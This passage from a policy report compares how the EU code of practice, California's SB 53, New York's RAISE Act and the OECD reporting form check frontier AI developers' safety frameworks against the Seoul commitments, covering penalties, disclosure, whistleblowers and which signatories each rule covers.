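These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission could not enforce them for another year, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can now request information, demand access to a model or order a recall. Article 101 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For models already on the market when the duties began to apply, enforcement starts in 2027, according to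 the Society for Computers and Law's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office alone now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so one regulator oversees both a chatbot and the model it runs on. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, dates the new powers to 2 August 2026. The change strengthens the regulator but does not appear to alter the framework duties, because the safety chapter covers models and not the systems built on them.

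The AI Office's ability to use all this information depends on its staff. The experts who led the chapter's drafting wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. They pointed out that AISI, which has no regulation to enforce, had been better at recruiting specialists from the leading developers. A European Parliament summary of the 2026 amendments includes a promise of "adequate" staff and money, but no figures.

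### California's SB 53

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies in full to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires such a company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The company may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what it removed and why.

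The framework must cover ten topics, including thresholds, mitigations, security for unreleased model weights, internal governance and the use of outside assessors. All five also appear in the Seoul text. The list contains nothing like the Seoul promise to stop. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, notes that the bill sets no particular standards for what companies disclose. A company could therefore comply with a weak framework, as long as the framework addressed every topic and the company followed it.

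A company that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, even if no one is harmed. If Larkmoor, the hypothetical signatory whose tests finished three weeks after its launch, were large enough for the law to apply, breaking its framework would be one violation. Its announcement that it had tested the model might be another, as a misleading statement. Only the state's Attorney General could sue, and a court would decide the case.

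The Attorney General would first have to learn of the late test. State officials do not routinely inspect test records. The Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, receives reports of serious incidents and confidential summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, but neither would reveal a late test. The most likely source would be a Larkmoor employee. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage these risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General. A late amendment removed contractors from that protection, so it would not cover an outside tester who noticed the dates.

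Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) makes this its main criticism. The advocacy group argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement to meet objections. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company the law fully covers.

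The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations thought even this was too much. They called a $1 million fine excessive for what could be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. They also objected to the revenue test, because a small company can build a dangerous model. This objection is strong in the case of the Seoul commitments, because several signatories are small companies.

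SB 53 would have helped most with the kind of delay that led to the complaint against Google. A large developer must now publish a report on a new frontier model no later than the day it deploys the model, including a summary of its risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Google published its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after release. Under the law, a release does not count as deployment if its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google might have claimed this exemption because it labeled the model "experimental", but the claim would have been unconvincing for a model open to the public. Google would not have had to name its testers, since the law requires developers to disclose only the extent of their involvement.

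SB 53 does less to prevent companies from weakening their promises. A company may make a material change to its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy eight weeks after the law took effect and gave its reasons the same day. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic had warned that without the bill, developers could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety programmes to compete.

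### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law uses California's size tests but applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. The two states require frameworks that cover the same topics, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the frameworks as identical, but the wording of the laws differs slightly. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while the text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A New York court might therefore reject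 a vague framework that a California court would accept.

The larger difference is a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which the developers will pay for. Every large developer must file a statement of its owners and contact details with the office, and the office must publish a list of the companies that have filed. This list will be the closest the United States has to an official register of companies required to have a framework. The office may also consider requiring companies to submit their frameworks, but the law does not yet require this.

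In New York, as in California, only the Attorney General can sue a company for breaking its framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The version of the law that the legislature passed in 2025 set these maximums at $10 million and $30 million.

| | EU code | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a framework | Companies that signed the code and have a model with systemic risk | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | The same, for models with a link to New York |
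| Who sees it | The AI Office in full, the public in summary where necessary | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions |
| Who can judge adherence | The company each year, and the AI Office | The Attorney General, through the courts | The Attorney General, through the courts |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (under the AI Act) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
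| Start | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 (2027 for older models) | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Federal action threatens both state laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

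### The OECD's questionnaire

Companies can report their progress on the New Delhi commitments on the OECD's form, the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*. One of its questions, taken almost directly from the Seoul commitments, is how an organisation defines the thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated", may be considered unreasonable. A footnote gives the Seoul commitments as an example of thresholds based on capabilities.

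Companies are also invited to give examples of situations where their models could pose intolerable risk, as paragraph II of the Seoul text requires. Later questions cover who has the authority to release a model, what evidence that person needs, and whether a government AI safety or security institute helps identify risks. Complete, honest answers would give a reviewer much of the information needed to judge adequacy.

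But a company without thresholds can also answer the threshold question by describing whatever policies or decision criteria it uses instead. The OECD publishes the answers but does not grade them against the Seoul text. The answers may be easier to compare than the earlier reports, because many questions now have checkboxes.

One of those boxes covers testing across languages and cultures and, according to a note, reflects the New Delhi commitments. The OECD had therefore put both summits' company pledges on a single form, which neither host government had done. The Geneva organisers could follow up on Seoul quickly by asking all twenty signatories to complete the form.

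### Which signatories the rules reach

In September 2026, the Commission's list of companies that had signed the code included nine of the twenty Seoul signatories. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, the one relevant here. Meta was not on the list. The safety chapter may not apply to every company that signed, because some may have no model with systemic risk.

It is harder to tell which signatories the American laws cover, because companies do not always disclose how much computing power they used. Three signatories have behaved as though the laws cover them. OpenAI and Anthropic have separate documents for their legal duties, and xAI renamed its framework the "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework" on 31 December 2025, the day before SB 53's requirement to publish a "frontier AI framework" took effect. For most of the others, the entry in the table is a judgement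 based on their size.

| Signatories | EU code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | Signed (xAI the safety chapter only) | Almost certainly covered |
| Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft | Signed | Enough revenue, so it depends on computing power |
| Cohere, Mistral AI | Signed | Unclear |
| Meta, Naver, Nvidia, Samsung Electronics | Not listed | Enough revenue, so it depends on computing power |
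| 01.AI, G42, Inflection AI, Magic, MiniMax, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | Not listed | Unclear, and the smallest are probably exempt |

The seven companies in the last row are the least likely to be subject to any binding rule. They include five of the six signatories that had published nothing by late 2025. Of the nine companies that signed the EU code, seven already had a framework on METR's list. The new rules therefore mostly cover companies that had already kept their promise to publish, and probably don't cover most of the signatories that had broken it.

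Some of the seven could still come under the AI Act without signing the code. The Act covers any company that offers a model with systemic risk in the EU, and the experts who led the code's drafting cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies and urged the Commission to keep the scope that narrow, for example by raising the threshold. If the Commission does this, it will be able to look more closely at the leading developers, but smaller Seoul signatories will be more likely to fall outside the scope.

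A company can sign the EU code without having kept its Seoul commitment. Mistral AI signed the code, but in June 2026 the Future of Life Institute had still found no published framework from the company. There are at least three possible explanations. Mistral may have given the AI Office a complete framework and decided that no public summary was necessary. It may have no model with systemic risk, so the safety chapter does not yet apply to it. Or it may be required to give the AI Office a framework and not have written one.

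The AI Office should know which of these is true, but the public cannot tell. The first two would be consistent with the code, but none would satisfy the Seoul commitments, which call for a published framework. Californian law would require Mistral to publish one only if the company met both size tests.

*What They Are Saying*, from the office of Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, also contrasts European disclosures, which go privately to a government agency, with Californian ones, which are less detailed but public. The European version is more useful to a regulator with technical staff, and the Californian one to journalists, researchers and competitors. Outsiders have the best chance of thoroughly checking companies subject to both, since a public claim that contradicts a confidential report would put a company at risk in both jurisdictions.

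### How close they come to a formal review

All three laws have an official mandate, which the independent scorecards lacked. They differ more on the other features of a formal review.

| Feature | EU code | California | New York | OECD questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official mandate | Yes, through the AI Act | Yes | Yes | To collect reports, not to judge them |
| Named reviewer | AI Office | Attorney General, but no routine review | Attorney General, with a new office for filings | None |
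| Stated criteria | Detailed | Ten topics, plus the company's own framework | The same ten topics | Questions, with no pass mark |
| Published findings for each company | Not part of the code | Only through a lawsuit | A list of filers, but findings only through a lawsuit | Companies' own answers |

The EU code comes closest, and the AI Office could complete the fourth feature by publishing a short conclusion on each company. It would have to follow the AI Act's confidentiality rules, but it could state whether a company had supplied an adequate framework without revealing trade secrets. California's annual reports on incidents and whistleblowers, due from January 2027, will not provide conclusions about each company because the law requires officials to make the reports anonymous.

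None of these regulators is responsible for checking the Seoul commitments. A company could satisfy the AI Office and still have broken a Seoul promise, as Mistral may have done. It could also keep its Seoul promises and fail to satisfy the AI Office, because the code contains many duties that nobody accepted at Seoul.

It is too early to judge how strictly officials will enforce the rules. New York cannot have punished anyone yet. By December 2026, the Commission had held its powers for only four months, and California's law had been in force for eleven. None of the legal commentaries cited here records a penalty, but most appeared before a regulator could have completed a case.

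### What the legislators drew on

Supporters of SB 53 presented it as a way to turn promises into law. Wiener's office wrote that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments", referring to pledges by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models and establish safety protocols. Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, made the same claim, and Brookings later described the law as an attempt to convert years of voluntary commitments into public accountability. These descriptions fit both the Seoul commitments and the White House pledges of 2023, and Wiener's office did not name either.

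In SB 53, California's legislators found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough. New York's legislators used nearly the same words in their law. Anthropic likewise wrote in its letter of support that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and other developers already followed. The committee's analysis lists an earlier Californian bill called SB 1047, the EU's AI Act, and a report by experts appointed by Governor Gavin Newsom as the inspirations for SB 53, and does not include the Seoul commitments.

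There is a good case that these laws would have come anyway. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024, two months before Seoul. An April 2024 version of SB 1047 (California Legislature, *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence*, 2024) would have created a state agency to review developers' yearly certifications and publish summaries of its findings. That was closer to a formal review than anything in SB 53. Newsom vetoed a later version of the bill that September, and the narrower SB 53 followed a year later. This suggests that the main obstacle to stronger checks in California was opposition within the state, which a summit review would probably not have changed.

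The Seoul commitments may still have influenced what the laws regulate. Three signatories had published a framework at the time of the Seoul summit, and twelve had by the time California passed SB 53. With twelve examples instead of three, legislators could more easily describe the framework as normal industry practice and require it by law. The EU code also asks companies to explain whether outsiders, including governments, influence their decisions to proceed, which closely resembles paragraph VIII of the Seoul text. The resemblance does not prove influence, because many of the same researchers and companies contributed to all these documents, and ideas about thresholds were circulating before any government adopted them.
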